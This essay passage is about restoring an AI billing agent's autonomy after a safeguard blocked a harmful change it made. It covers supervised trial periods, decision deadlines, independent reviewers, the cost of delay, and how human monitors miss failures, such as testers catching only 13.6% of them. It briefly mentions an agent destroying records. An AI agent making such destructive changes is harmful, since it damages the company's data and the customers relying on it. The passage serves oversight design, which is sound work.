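Near misses can show that a step was too large. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends starting at pilot scale and correcting the causes of near misses without waiting for crashes. When a safeguard blocks a harmful change, the billing company could keep the agent at its current stage until someone has found the cause.

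### Who decides, and by when?

Suspending an agent for a fixed period, such as 30 days, produces no evidence about it. A minimum period of supervised work can be useful, though, because the billing agent might complete 64 changes in an afternoon without handling any month-end invoices. The company could require a full billing cycle of supervised work as well as a number of clean changes.

A deadline for the decision is useful too, because otherwise a temporary restriction can become permanent simply because nobody revisits it. At the deadline, someone should have to either restore autonomy or say what evidence is missing and when they will review the decision again. Restored autonomy could also expire unless someone renews it, which would prompt the company to check whether the agent or its work has changed.

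The team that uses the agent knows its work best but also has the most to gain from restoring the agent's autonomy. With invoices overdue, the team may be tempted to accept 40 clean changes instead of the required 64. AI developers face the same temptation on a larger scale, since a pause can delay a release while competitors continue. Anthropic decided for itself when its new protections were good enough to restart its tests.

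The company can resist some of this pressure by writing down the conditions for restoration before the repair begins. Someone who isn't responsible for the team's output should then decide whether the agent has met them. If commercial reasons justify an exception, that person can record it as one, so nobody later mistakes it for evidence that the agent is safe.

An independent decision-maker may be too cautious about restoring autonomy. People will blame them if the agent destroys more records, but probably not if it spends an unnecessary year under review. They should therefore have to justify a refusal as carefully as an approval.

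### What it costs to wait

In the billing example, waiting a little too long is cheap. With perfect reviewers, each unnecessary review of a sound agent wastes $1, so requiring 601 clean changes instead of 64 would waste about $540. Many companies would pay that for extra reassurance. Requiring 15,000 would waste up to about $15,000, still less than the cost of one failure.

Waiting to restore autonomy costs more when failures are less serious or reviewers miss more of them. If a failure costs $20,000, each unnecessary review wastes $3. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did, a $5 review of a sound agent's change prevents about 54 cents of losses and wastes $4.46.

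These figures leave out the people who are waiting for the work. A customer with a wrong bill waits longer for a correction, and in a pilot like Utah's, a slower review could leave a patient waiting for medicine. Delay can also keep an agent that has improved from ever showing it. Esterwood makes this point about robots in the University of Michigan School of Information's account. Robert adds that people may work around a robot they no longer trust and do their own jobs worse as a result. Employees at the billing company might make hurried changes by hand or turn to another AI tool that nobody monitors.

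Reviewers can also catch less the longer they review, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands later in a session. If the billing company keeps reviewing every change for months, it should rotate its reviewers and use seeded checks like those Weber and Taneja recommend.
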